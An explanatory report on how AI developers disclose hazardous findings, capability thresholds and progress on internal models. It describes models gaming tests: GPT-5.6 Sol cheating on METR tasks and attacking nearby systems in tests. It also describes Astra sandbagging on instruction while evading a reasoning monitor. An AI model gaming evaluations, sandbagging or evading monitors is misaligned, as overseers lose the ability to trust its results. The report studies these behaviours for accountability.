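5. When does the hazard expire? A software flaw loses most of its danger once people install the fix. Nobody can issue a fix for a method of making a pathogen deadlier, so that may have to stay secret indefinitely.

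Software researchers commonly give a program's maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. In November 2026, Google and Anthropic announced shorter deadlines. Anthropic argued that if one AI model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too, so keeping it secret protects users for less time than it once did.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a disclosure deadline of 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with flaws Anthropic reports in January 2027. If attackers are already using a flaw, the target is seven days. Once a fix exists, Anthropic generally waits another 30 days before publishing full technical details, so users have time to install it. Google's security research team, Project Zero, will move to a 60-day deadline in February 2027 and a 30-day deadline in January 2028, according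 to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*.

Shorter deadlines help only if software maintainers can meet them. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, warned that eventually "the software maintainers are just going to burn out and give up". OpenAI, by contrast, usually publishes a flaw only after the software's maker agrees. That is easier on maintainers, but it lets a slow or embarrassed company prolong the secrecy.

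### An example: a model that finds software flaws

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer from the hospital example, trains a new model and has it search widely used software for flaws. Its previous model found 15 serious ones. The new model finds 600, and maintainers have fixed 20 of them so far. Larkfield could sort what it knows as follows.

| Item | Who sees it first | Reason | When the public sees it |
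|---|---|---|---|
| Headline finding: the new model finds far more serious flaws | Public | Anyone who runs software needs to prepare for a wave of urgent updates | At once |
| Both models' scores on a public benchmark | Public | The scores show the size of the jump and reveal no flaw | At once |
| Number of flaws, their severity and the rate of false alarms | Public | Outsiders need these figures to judge the headline | At once |
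| Outline of the method, with its cost and limitations | Public | Readers can see how much human help the model had | At once |
| Detailed elicitation techniques | Testing institutes and other developers | Evaluators need them to repeat the test, but attackers could use them on other models | When they no longer give attackers an advantage |
| Names of affected vendors and products | Each vendor, for its own products | A name tells attackers where to search | Usually at the disclosure deadline |
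| Exact details of unfixed flaws | The maintainer of each program | Only the maintainer can fix the flaw, and anyone else could exploit it | 30 days after a fix, or at the deadline |
| Working attack code | The maintainer, if needed to reproduce the flaw | It lets unskilled people carry out the attack | Possibly never |
| A way round the model's own safeguards | Larkfield's safety staff and a government testing institute | Any user of the model could try it | In outline, after the repair |
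| Training data and methods | Larkfield, and governments if they ask | Mostly a trade secret, and Larkfield should say so | When Larkfield chooses |

Larkfield might have to keep the headline confidential if most of the 600 flaws came from one mistake that programmers make everywhere, because naming the mistake would send attackers looking for it. In that case, Larkfield should warn the affected maintainers first, then say publicly only that the model has improved sharply. Anthropic's policy takes the same approach to flaws that many projects share.

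Researchers disagree most about vendors' names. Since July 2025 Project Zero has published the vendor, the product and the deadline within a week of reporting a flaw, according to Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025). Willis (2025) explained for the team that a supplier may have fixed its code long before the companies that build on it pass the fix to their customers. Early notice gives those companies time to prepare. Anthropic, by contrast, keeps a project's name secret until the deadline has passed.

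The right policy can depend on the software. On 3 November 2026 Google Project Zero listed new reports about Apple's "macOS Frameworks" and "Image Frameworks". Attackers already study Apple's products, so the listing gives them little help. The name of a small library that one volunteer maintains could help them much more. Larkfield might reasonably name large vendors early and withhold the names of small projects.

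Anthropic faced much the same choices in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations instead of the public (Schneier on Security, *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, 2026). *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the main finding, an outline of the method and a benchmark result. In the benchmark, the model turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks 181 times, compared with twice for an earlier model. The paper notes that the test version of Firefox lacked some of the browser's usual defences. It describes a few repaired flaws in detail and leaves out the rest, because more than 99% of the flaws found still had no fix.

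A hostile blog post, flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, complained that the model's system card had no count of flaws, no breakdown by severity and no rate of false alarms. This complaint about the card is fair, because attackers could not have used any of those figures to locate the flaws. Anthropic (2026) has since put them on a public dashboard. By 2 November, security firms working with the company had reviewed 6,376 of its findings and confirmed 94.2% as real flaws. Anthropic had sent another 3,225 to maintainers without that review.

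### Proving later what a developer knew

If a developer withholds the evidence, outsiders have to take its claims on trust. A *cryptographic hash* can reduce that problem. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always produces the same string, and changing a single comma produces a completely different one.

The developer publishes a hash of a document that describes a flaw, but keeps the document itself secret. Once there is a fix, it publishes the document. Anyone can then compute the document's hash with the same function and check that it matches the one published earlier.

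With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly work backwards from *h* to *d*, so publishing the hash doesn't reveal the flaw. The developer also can't substitute a different flaw later, because finding a second document with the same hash is infeasible. The document must be hard to guess, however. If it contained only a product's name, an attacker could hash the names of well-known products and look for a match. Including a full technical description or a long random number in the document prevents this.

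Anthropic used hashes for Mythos Preview. In their post of 7 April 2026, Carlini and colleagues published 15 of them, covering, among other things, attacks on web browsers, a way past a phone's lock screen, and flaws in cryptography software. They promised to replace each hash with the document behind it within 135 days of reporting the flaw. In mid-July the post still showed only the hashes, but the deadline for a flaw reported on launch day was not until 20 August.

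They also admitted in a footnote that a hash proves nothing about a file's contents and that the files "could be empty". Until Anthropic opens a file, the hash shows only that the company had some file. Even afterwards, the hash doesn't show that the flaw was serious or that the company warned the right people promptly.

Anthropic later set up a public ledger of hashes, which had 7,349 entries on 2 November. By then the company had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of 629 that maintainers had fixed. The ledger shows only a hash and a date until Anthropic reports the flaw to a maintainer, when it adds the flaw's severity. When the disclosure period ends, it adds the project's name and the type of flaw, and readers can download the original document and check it against the hash (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026).

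Anthropic never removes a hash from the ledger. Otherwise, a company could publish thousands of hashes and quietly delete the ones that turned out to be mistakes. The dates are weaker evidence because they come from Anthropic's own records and may be earlier than the day it computed or published the hash. An outsider who wants proof of timing needs a dated copy of the ledger.

Publishing a hash also doesn't force a company to release the details on time. About three weeks after the ledger's launch, Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, counted ten flaws that had passed the 90-day deadline with no details published. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, he reported that count and noted that the ledger omitted the only Mythos flaw listed with a public identification number in the original announcement. By November Anthropic had added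 that flaw and revealed dozens of others, but it was giving maintainers 30 extra days on serious flaws that were already overdue, Infosecurity Magazine reported.

### When "hazard" means embarrassment

A company could easily call anything it would rather not publish a hazard, because the term is broad. Bostrom's list includes an "intellectual property hazard", the risk that a rival will obtain a firm's secrets, and an "embarrassment hazard". The Frontier Model Forum would keep training data private because of misuse, attention hazards and "proprietary concerns", so an outsider can't tell which reason is decisive. The companies that helped to shape these rules would also benefit from a generous reading of them.

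But some of the hazards are real, and a company that published everything to prove its good faith would reveal unfixed flaws to criminals. Protecting a trade secret can also be legitimate. California's law lets developers redact trade secrets openly, so they don't need to disguise them as dangers to the public. A developer can answer much of the objection by giving a separate reason for each thing it withholds.

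Outsiders who can't see what a company is withholding can still look for signs of its motive in how it handles the information. A company that fears misuse has little reason to hide the information from a government testing institute that can keep it secret, while one that fears embarrassment may be especially reluctant to share it with the institute. A company with a genuine safety concern should also be able to describe who might misuse the information and name a date or event after which it will publish.

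Disclosing that a company ran a test too late, used a small sample or got a high rate of false alarms would barely help an attacker, so a company that withholds one of these facts probably has a motive other than security. Details of a failed safeguard are both dangerous and embarrassing until the company repairs the fault, and mostly embarrassing afterwards.

Anthropic's agreements with the organisations testing Mythos Preview show how hard these motives can be to separate. The company at first required them to keep their discoveries confidential, and critics said this left smaller organisations exposed to attack, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*. An Anthropic spokeswoman said the partners had originally asked for confidentiality, Tech Brew reported. A software company has a good reason to keep quiet about an unfixed flaw in its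 product, but it may also prefer that its customers never hear about it.

In May 2026 Anthropic changed the rule to let partners share what they found if they followed responsible disclosure practices. Representative Josh Gottheimer encouraged OpenAI and other competitors to do something similar, according to Quartz (2026). The new rule still protects information about unfixed flaws, which suggests that the original rule was broader than safety required.

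## Stating how dangerous a model is

When a developer describes the results it has chosen to publish, most people outside the company see only a sentence or two, such as "the model does not cross our threshold". To check that claim, they have to find the tests it is based on.

### From a test result to a public sentence

To state how dangerous a model is, a developer picks a test, decides how hard to try to get the model's best performance, compares the score with those of people or earlier models, sets a threshold, judges several results together and words the conclusion. A biology test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows what a reader needs to know about each step.

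The *test* has 60 multiple-choice questions about the stages of making a biological weapon, mostly on practical knowledge picked up in laboratories or from colleagues. OpenAI wrote it with the company Gryphon Scientific and never published it, so Astra is unlikely to have memorised the answers. Readers need to know what a test covers, whether the model could have seen it, and how closely it resembles the dangerous task, since someone who can pick the right answer from four options may still be unable to do the laboratory work.

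*Elicitation* matters here because OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous questions, and Astra refused many. It scored 63.33%, equivalent to 38 correct answers. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score was 90%, or 54 answers. Astra's real ability is probably between the two scores, because it might have got some of the refused questions wrong. A reader needs both scores, along with the tools, time and number of attempts the model had.

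The *comparison* is with human experts. OpenAI took the most common expert answer to each question, and these answers were right 80% of the time. This is a demanding standard, because a group's most common answer is often better than a typical member's. For a virology test, OpenAI instead used 31%, roughly the score that the top fifth of 36 experts reached. The average expert scored 22.1%. Readers need to know how many experts took part and which of them the developer chose as the standard.

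The *threshold* in OpenAI's safety framework is based on real-world harm. A model is High in biology if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. No quiz measures that directly, so OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" for each test, a score it treats as a warning sign. These were Astra's results on the four tests for High.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
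|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Practical knowledge (the 60 questions) | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

Astra passed two of the four thresholds on the unadjusted scores and three on the adjusted ones. OpenAI judged that, as a precaution, it should treat Astra as High. It added that two of the tests may have become too easy to distinguish between models, and that laboratory studies with people might change its conclusion. To check a judgement like this, readers need to know how the developer combines conflicting test results.

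The wording varies within the same card. In the biology section, OpenAI writes that it is "treating Astra as High capability", but in the introduction to its risk assessments, it says it "determined" that Astra reaches the High level. Someone who read only the introduction would think OpenAI had established that Astra is dangerous.

### What the stock phrases assert

A developer that *treats a model as High as a precaution* is reporting a decision to apply the safeguards a dangerous model would need, without claiming to have shown that this model is dangerous. In an earlier post on cybersecurity, OpenAI planned "as though each new model could reach" High. This policy covered future models and made no claim about any particular one.

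A developer that says it *cannot rule out* a danger has not shown that its model is below the threshold, either because the model did well on the tests or because the tests were too weak or unfinished to settle the matter. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 contains an early example. The company could not rule out that Opus 4 would give the level of help with weapons that its stricter ASL-3 safeguards were meant for, so it released the model with those safeguards. It helps to know which results prevented the developer from ruling the danger out, and what further test would settle the question.

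A developer that says its model *reached* or *meets* a threshold is claiming that the model has the ability the threshold describes. This is a much stronger claim, and it needs evidence for every part of the threshold's definition.

The claim that a model has *not crossed* a threshold is the hardest to check, because one success can prove that a model has an ability, but a failure may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough. The phrase also covers both a model far below the threshold and one just under it. It applies only to the model tested. OpenAI reported on 3 September 2026 that Astra did not reach High for AI self-improvement, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached it less than three months later.

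### OpenAI's wording on Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of results. The post contained no scores, so outsiders couldn't tell how close Astra was to the threshold. But OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security controls, which suggests it took the possibility seriously.

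By 18 August OpenAI had "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold. That wording left the question open, but it referred to positive evidence of the danger rather than a failure to rule it out. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated, "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold". The system card, published two days later, said that Astra "reaches" the threshold and gave most of the evidence.

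Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems, without human intervention.
- Given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of cyberattack on hardened targets from start to finish.

OpenAI also told the public, more simply, that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". This version is easier to understand, but it omits the word "critical" and the severity requirement. It also sounds closer to the definition of High, which already covered working attacks on "well-defended systems".

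The strongest evidence came from OpenAI's experts, who gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and an operating system's kernel (its core) and told it to break into both. The experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. Astra produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the usual defences. They asked it to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra broke into the kernel within 12 hours.

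An outside security company, Irregular, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The successful attacks used previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Differences in the targets and the effort may explain the gap between these results and OpenAI's.

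All this is good evidence that Astra was far better at hacking than its predecessor and could break into at least two hardened products. It is weaker evidence that Astra could break into "many" critical systems. OpenAI withheld the product names because the flaws might still be unfixed, so outsiders have to trust its judgement that "many" is accurate. A mistaken Critical rating would at least lead to stricter safeguards, though some critics suspect that such warnings also serve as marketing.

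ExploitBench is a public benchmark of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. Astra's perfect score on it deserves less weight because, on one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different one it remembered. OpenAI reported this and built a second test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. On that test, Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, so memory can't account for the whole improvement.

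Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that Astra represented a "critical" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI had written about capability, meaning what a model can do. Risk also depends on who can use the model and whether the safeguards work. OpenAI claimed the same day that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Critics can dispute that claim, but a Critical capability rating does not contradict it.

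### Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model with CB-1 capabilities can significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain known weapons. CB-2 concerns new weapons, which only rare specialists could otherwise design. In July 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as CB-1 but not CB-2. It used softer wording for the weaker Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic said, with some uncertainty, that the model's help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons was "limited".

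In June, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A reader told only that the model did not cross CB-2 would learn neither of these things.

A model can give attackers that much help and still be below the threshold partly because of how the threshold is defined. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that CB-2 previously described help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. To cross the new threshold, a model must be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic called the change a clarification, and it appeared in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 in late May, shortly before the close call on Mythos 5. The timing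 doesn't show that Anthropic changed the threshold to avoid crossing it, and the new definition is easier to test. But Mythos 5 might have crossed the old threshold, and a developer that rewords a threshold should report whether its model crosses each version.

The evidence for CB-2 judgements is also thin in places. For Mythos 5.1, released in September, Anthropic relied heavily on a small number of experts, and only three assessed how much the model could help with chemical weapons. Anthropic disclosed no review of chemical and biological risks by an outside evaluator.

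A risk rating can also change when a model has gained no new abilities. In September Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", which it attributed to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Giving the reason is more useful than giving the rating alone, because readers can see that Anthropic had become less sure of its earlier assessment.

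### Results with and without safeguards

Anthropic's statement about Mythos 5 "without safeguards" describes a version of the model that most customers could never use. The statement is still important because safeguards can fail and thieves can steal a model. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research group FAR AI, argues that developers must test models both before and after adding safeguards, and publish both results.

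If a developer reports results only for the version with safeguards, readers don't learn what an attacker could do after getting round them. A model may also look safe only because it is too weak to help, and its safeguards might be inadequate for a stronger successor. If the developer reports results only for the version without safeguards, readers learn the worst case but not whether ordinary users can get dangerous help.

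Bowen and colleagues illustrated this with four older models. They measured knowledge with a set of chemistry questions, then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70–75% of the knowledge questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests, while o1 complied with fewer than 15%. A knowledge score alone would have made them look equally dangerous. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used harmless-looking questions instead, and they chose their risk thresholds arbitrarily. The case study shows why both measurements are useful, but it is not a safety assessment of those models.

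OpenAI's publications on Astra include results for several versions of the model. For the more advanced biology tests, OpenAI used a "helpful-only" version trained not to refuse. Some of the cybersecurity results in *Path to Astra* came from Daybreak Blue, a version with wider access for defensive security work. OpenAI says in a note under the chart that customers would not get this version by default. Someone who shared the chart without the note would overstate what the ordinary product can do.

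OpenAI also measured how often its models refused requests meant to trick them into helping with cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra failed to refuse about one in twelve, though OpenAI also uses classifiers and monitoring as safeguards.

In another test, OpenAI checked whether models would attack nearby systems instead of doing their assigned task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do this in 56% of runs. Astra never did. On 9 September OpenAI revised the card to warn that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". OpenAI had designed the test after the Hugging Face incident, and a model can do well on a familiar kind of test but still misbehave elsewhere.

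### How method changes the number

Developers and evaluators can get very different figures from the same test runs. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "50% time horizon", which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explained that this does not measure how long the model can work without stopping.

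GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, by exploiting faults in the test software or using methods that the task prohibited. METR calculated the result in three ways:

| How METR scored cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

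The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. The usual method is a sensible way to measure honest work, but it may understate what the model could do if it did not cheat. Counting cheating as success may overstate the model's ability, because finding an answer key requires different skills from writing a complex program. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the middle estimate is so uncertain.

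METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* noted that the lowest would put the model roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6. A company or critic could quote whichever METR figure suited its case.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR said OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions that relied on confidential information. It asked readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

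METR's claim about cheating was narrower than some of the coverage. METR had detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The Decoder wrote in its headline that GPT-5.6 Sol cheats "more than any model before it", which would include models that METR had never tested and cheating that nobody had noticed.

### Weak elicitation, then and now

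Up to 2025, developers sometimes published scores far below what their models could achieve. Anthropic reported a score of 0.24 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a set of AI research tasks, although METR had already obtained 0.51 from an older Claude model on the same tasks. Google DeepMind raised a score on its own AI research test from about 0.15 to 0.72 by giving the model several attempts instead of one. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better methods, one set of scores rose from 5% to 100%. Meta was probably right that its model wasn't dangerous, but its tests had not shown that.

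System cards in 2026 contain more of the information needed to spot such errors. In the Astra card, OpenAI gives the hours, tools and level of effort for its main hacking tests, in which Astra could run up to 64 helper agents at once. It calls its results a lower bound because Astra might show more ability with better prompts, further training or longer runs. But OpenAI did not use the maximum effort in every test. For one test of AI research ability, it cut the time limit from ten hours to five.

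Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 two hours of tool use and a million tokens (short pieces of text) for a task on designing RNA, while human participants had two to three hours. A million tokens cost about $50, probably less than a specialist earns in an hour, and an attacker could easily spend more. Anthropic could show whether a bigger budget raises the model's score by publishing results at several budgets.

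A stronger model may also be able to *sandbag*, or underperform on purpose. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do this on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. OpenAI then told Astra to hide this from a program that read its written reasoning. The program caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model sandbagged covertly. This makes low scores less reassuring, especially when a developer relies on them to claim that a model has not crossed a threshold. The experiment doesn't show that Astra sandbags of its own accord, since it was following instructions.

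### One finding in three wordings

In OpenAI's browser test, Astra attacked particular products and had access to their source code. OpenAI initially limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. An alarming headline about the test might read, "AI can now break into any computer without human help." Readers would then believe that no computer was safe and that anyone with a ChatGPT account could carry out the attack.

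A bland announcement might read, "Astra offers stronger cybersecurity capabilities, with safeguards to match." OpenAI could defend every word, but readers would think Astra was a routine upgrade. A hospital's IT manager would have no reason to start installing browser updates faster.

An exact version would be longer: "In a laboratory test, Astra found unknown flaws in a widely used browser and built a working attack on the browser's official release. This took 41 hours. Astra had the source code, and people set its goals but gave it no technical advice. An outside tester saw no successful attack on fully hardened targets." Readers would learn that the danger is real and that the demonstration had limits. OpenAI should also publish the number of failed attempts, so that readers can estimate how often Astra would succeed if OpenAI repeated the test.

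### A checklist for judging a capability claim

1. Is the developer reporting a finding, a doubt or a precaution?
2. Which version of the model did the testers use, and which safeguards were on?
3. Could the model have memorised the answers or cheated, and how did the testers score that?
4. Did the model have as much time, money and help as a serious attacker would?
5. Who were the human experts in the comparison, and did they work under similar conditions?
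6. Does the evidence cover every part of the threshold's definition, and has the developer recently changed that definition?
7. What result would have led the developer to the opposite conclusion?
8. Did anyone outside the company check the claim, and could the company have stopped them from publishing?

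## Disclosing progress on unreleased models

Under American law, the public gets no report on models that developers use only internally, because the quarterly summaries that states require are confidential. The public therefore learns about these models, and how fast they are improving, mostly through voluntary disclosure. Yet unreleased models were involved in some of the worst accidents of 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*.

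### Four kinds of information

Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report four categories of information about the models they use for sensitive internal work, such as doing AI research, generating training data and testing other models for safety.

| Category | What the developer would disclose | Main benefit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones, where they are much stronger, their scores on a few public benchmarks, and their share of the computing power the company spends on running models | Outsiders can see how fast AI is advancing inside the company | Rivals learn about its research strategy and may speed up |
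| Usage | The models' tasks, how long they work without human direction, and how many changes to the training process a human expert reviews | Outsiders can estimate how much damage an internal accident could do | Rivals learn how the company works, and regulators may object to the models' independence |
| Safeguards | Monitoring and controls, attempts to defeat them, and results of tests for misaligned behaviour | Outside experts can find weaknesses | Attackers, or a misaligned model, could use the details to get round the safeguards |
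| Governance | Prohibited uses, who has access, what behaviour the company watches for, and how often it reviews its rules | Outsiders can judge whether a few insiders could misuse the models | Weak rules embarrass the company, and rivals may cite them to excuse their own |

To reduce the risks, Charnock and colleagues recommend that companies publish summaries and give the details confidentially to evaluators and regulators. A company could also report a ratio instead of its total computing power, or tell a regulator about a new model family immediately and the public after a short delay. They think it is fairly safe to describe how a company trains a model to behave well, but riskier to describe the monitoring meant to catch misbehavior.

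Confidentiality protects a company less from embarrassment, since a regulator may still dislike what it reads. Charnock and colleagues reply that finding a bad practice early is in the company's own interest. That is a good reason for a company to look for problems, but little reason to report one it already knows about.

They would start with four items that they think offer a lot of information at little cost:

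1. Which worrying behaviours the company watches for, and what it plans to do if it sees them.
2. How its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models in relevant fields, such as hacking.
3. Which safeguards apply to the internal models.
4. What share of changes to its training process human experts review, and how they do it.

The third item matters because a company may use models internally without the safeguards it applies to public ones. In *We can't trust them completely*, Gioino (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged running models without some of the usual safeguards in tests where the models broke into other organisations' systems. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI told her and other reporters that the safety tests companies publish may not represent how they use their models.

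Larkfield, the invented developer, could cover all four items in a paragraph: "Our best internal model is much better than our public one at finding software flaws and about as good at biology. We watch for attempts to leave the test environment or falsify logs, and we suspend the model if we see either. A separate program monitors everything the model does. Human experts read 70% of the changes to our training code line by line this quarter, down from 85%." A rival would learn little from this about how to build a better model, but a regulator would know to ask about the 70%.

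Charnock and colleagues want a report every 90 days or whenever a company's use of internal models changes significantly, whichever comes sooner. They prefer a regular report to a section in a system card, because companies keep using models for research between releases. A change might count as significant if it undermines the company's published argument that its internal use is safe. If little has changed, the company could mostly reaffirm its last report. The weakness is that the company decides what counts as significant, and it may rush the reports if they are frequent.

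The 90-day limit alone would probably be too slow for the pace of AI development in 2026. Anthropic finished training three internal models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Under the proposal, each model could have triggered its own report.

### Anthropic's index and OpenAI's intern

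In September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads". The estimate was under 1% in February and 26% in August. People still supervise this work, which Anthropic labels AL4.

Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to make the ratings. A model might overrate work done by another version of Claude, and outsiders can't check the ratings because they can't see the tasks. A constant bias would not explain such a steep rise, but a change in the rating model or in the records it read might explain part of it.

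The index also does not measure how much faster research is going. Suppose 26% meant 26% of researchers' time, Claude did this part instantly, and everything else took as long as before. Research would then take 74% as long, so it would go about 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, or smaller, if people spend a long time checking the results.

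OpenAI announced a milestone instead of a percentage. On 6 September it said that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work, and Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. A milestone is easy to understand, but outsiders can't tell from it how quickly OpenAI is approaching the next one, an AI researcher, which it aims to have by March 2028.

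### What "Perplexity and Intelligence" reveals

OpenAI's essay of 22 November gives outsiders a series of measurements to follow. In it, Jakub Pachocki reports the log-perplexity of the company's base models, which are models after their first stage of training (pretraining) on a huge body of data. If a model gives the tokens that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, then:

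log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*

A perfect predictor would score zero. The third column below shows each score as a typical probability (the geometric mean), assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token | Ability that OpenAI links to this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
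| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Model used on open mathematics problems | About 0.76 | 47% | "Groundbreaking" mathematical results |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki expects new abilities in the last range but doesn't know what they will be, and OpenAI may not be testing for them. Nobody predicted which abilities would appear at the earlier levels either.

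The chart also covers the next internal model, which scores better than GPT-6.2. Mowshowitz noticed that the scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then improved sharply from GPT-5.3 on. OpenAI attributes the improvement in 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation. Pachocki warns that AI could set off an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

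Pachocki proposes that developers agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross it until they can monitor AI behaviour well enough. They would first have to reach a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. The industry would then set the next limit. Pachocki named neither a first limit nor a starting date (The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*). He also did not say who would verify compliance, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). In a later essay, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that the first threshold should focus on whether people can still monitor the models (People Matters' *OpenAI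 proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*).

Perplexity has serious weaknesses as the basis for a limit, and Mint's *Explained* lists four that Pachocki himself conceded. Companies use different data, the score doesn't correspond to any useful task, and nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach. Near that minimum, a small drop might bring a large gain in ability, so it is hard to know where to set the limit. Most seriously, the score leaves out everything a company does after pretraining. Teaching a model to reason step by step makes it far more capable without lowering its log-perplexity, which is how GPT-5.2 could be so much better than GPT-4 with a similar score. A company could therefore comply with a perplexity limit and still build a much more dangerous model.

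Models' errors are difficult to compare even on the same data, because companies may use different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. If one company's tokenizer cuts a file into 1,000 tokens and another's cuts it into 800, the second company's model has more text to predict at each step. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggests measuring the error per byte of the original file, which would correct for this.

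### Mathematical results

A company can also reveal the strength of an unreleased model by publishing its output. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs that Lean can check, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. The Riemann hypothesis proof, which the Lean and Mathlib communities said they had verified, similarly showed outsiders some of what Anthropic's research version of Claude could do.

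Proofs are unusually good evidence because outsiders can check them without access to the model, whereas they have to trust the company's account of how it ran a benchmark test. But a correct proof doesn't show how much the mathematician contributed, how many attempts failed or how much computing power the work took. A company that wants others to judge its model should publish all three. It should also describe how the model performs in dangerous fields, because a model that can prove an old conjecture may be much better at finding software flaws too, and a hospital's IT manager couldn't tell that from a list of theorems.

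### How outsiders can check the figures

To check most other claims, an independent evaluator needs access inside the company. METR's cross-company review relied on access to four developers' internal models. An evaluator with such access can run its own tests, but it also needs the company's records and staff to measure how fast the company is improving.

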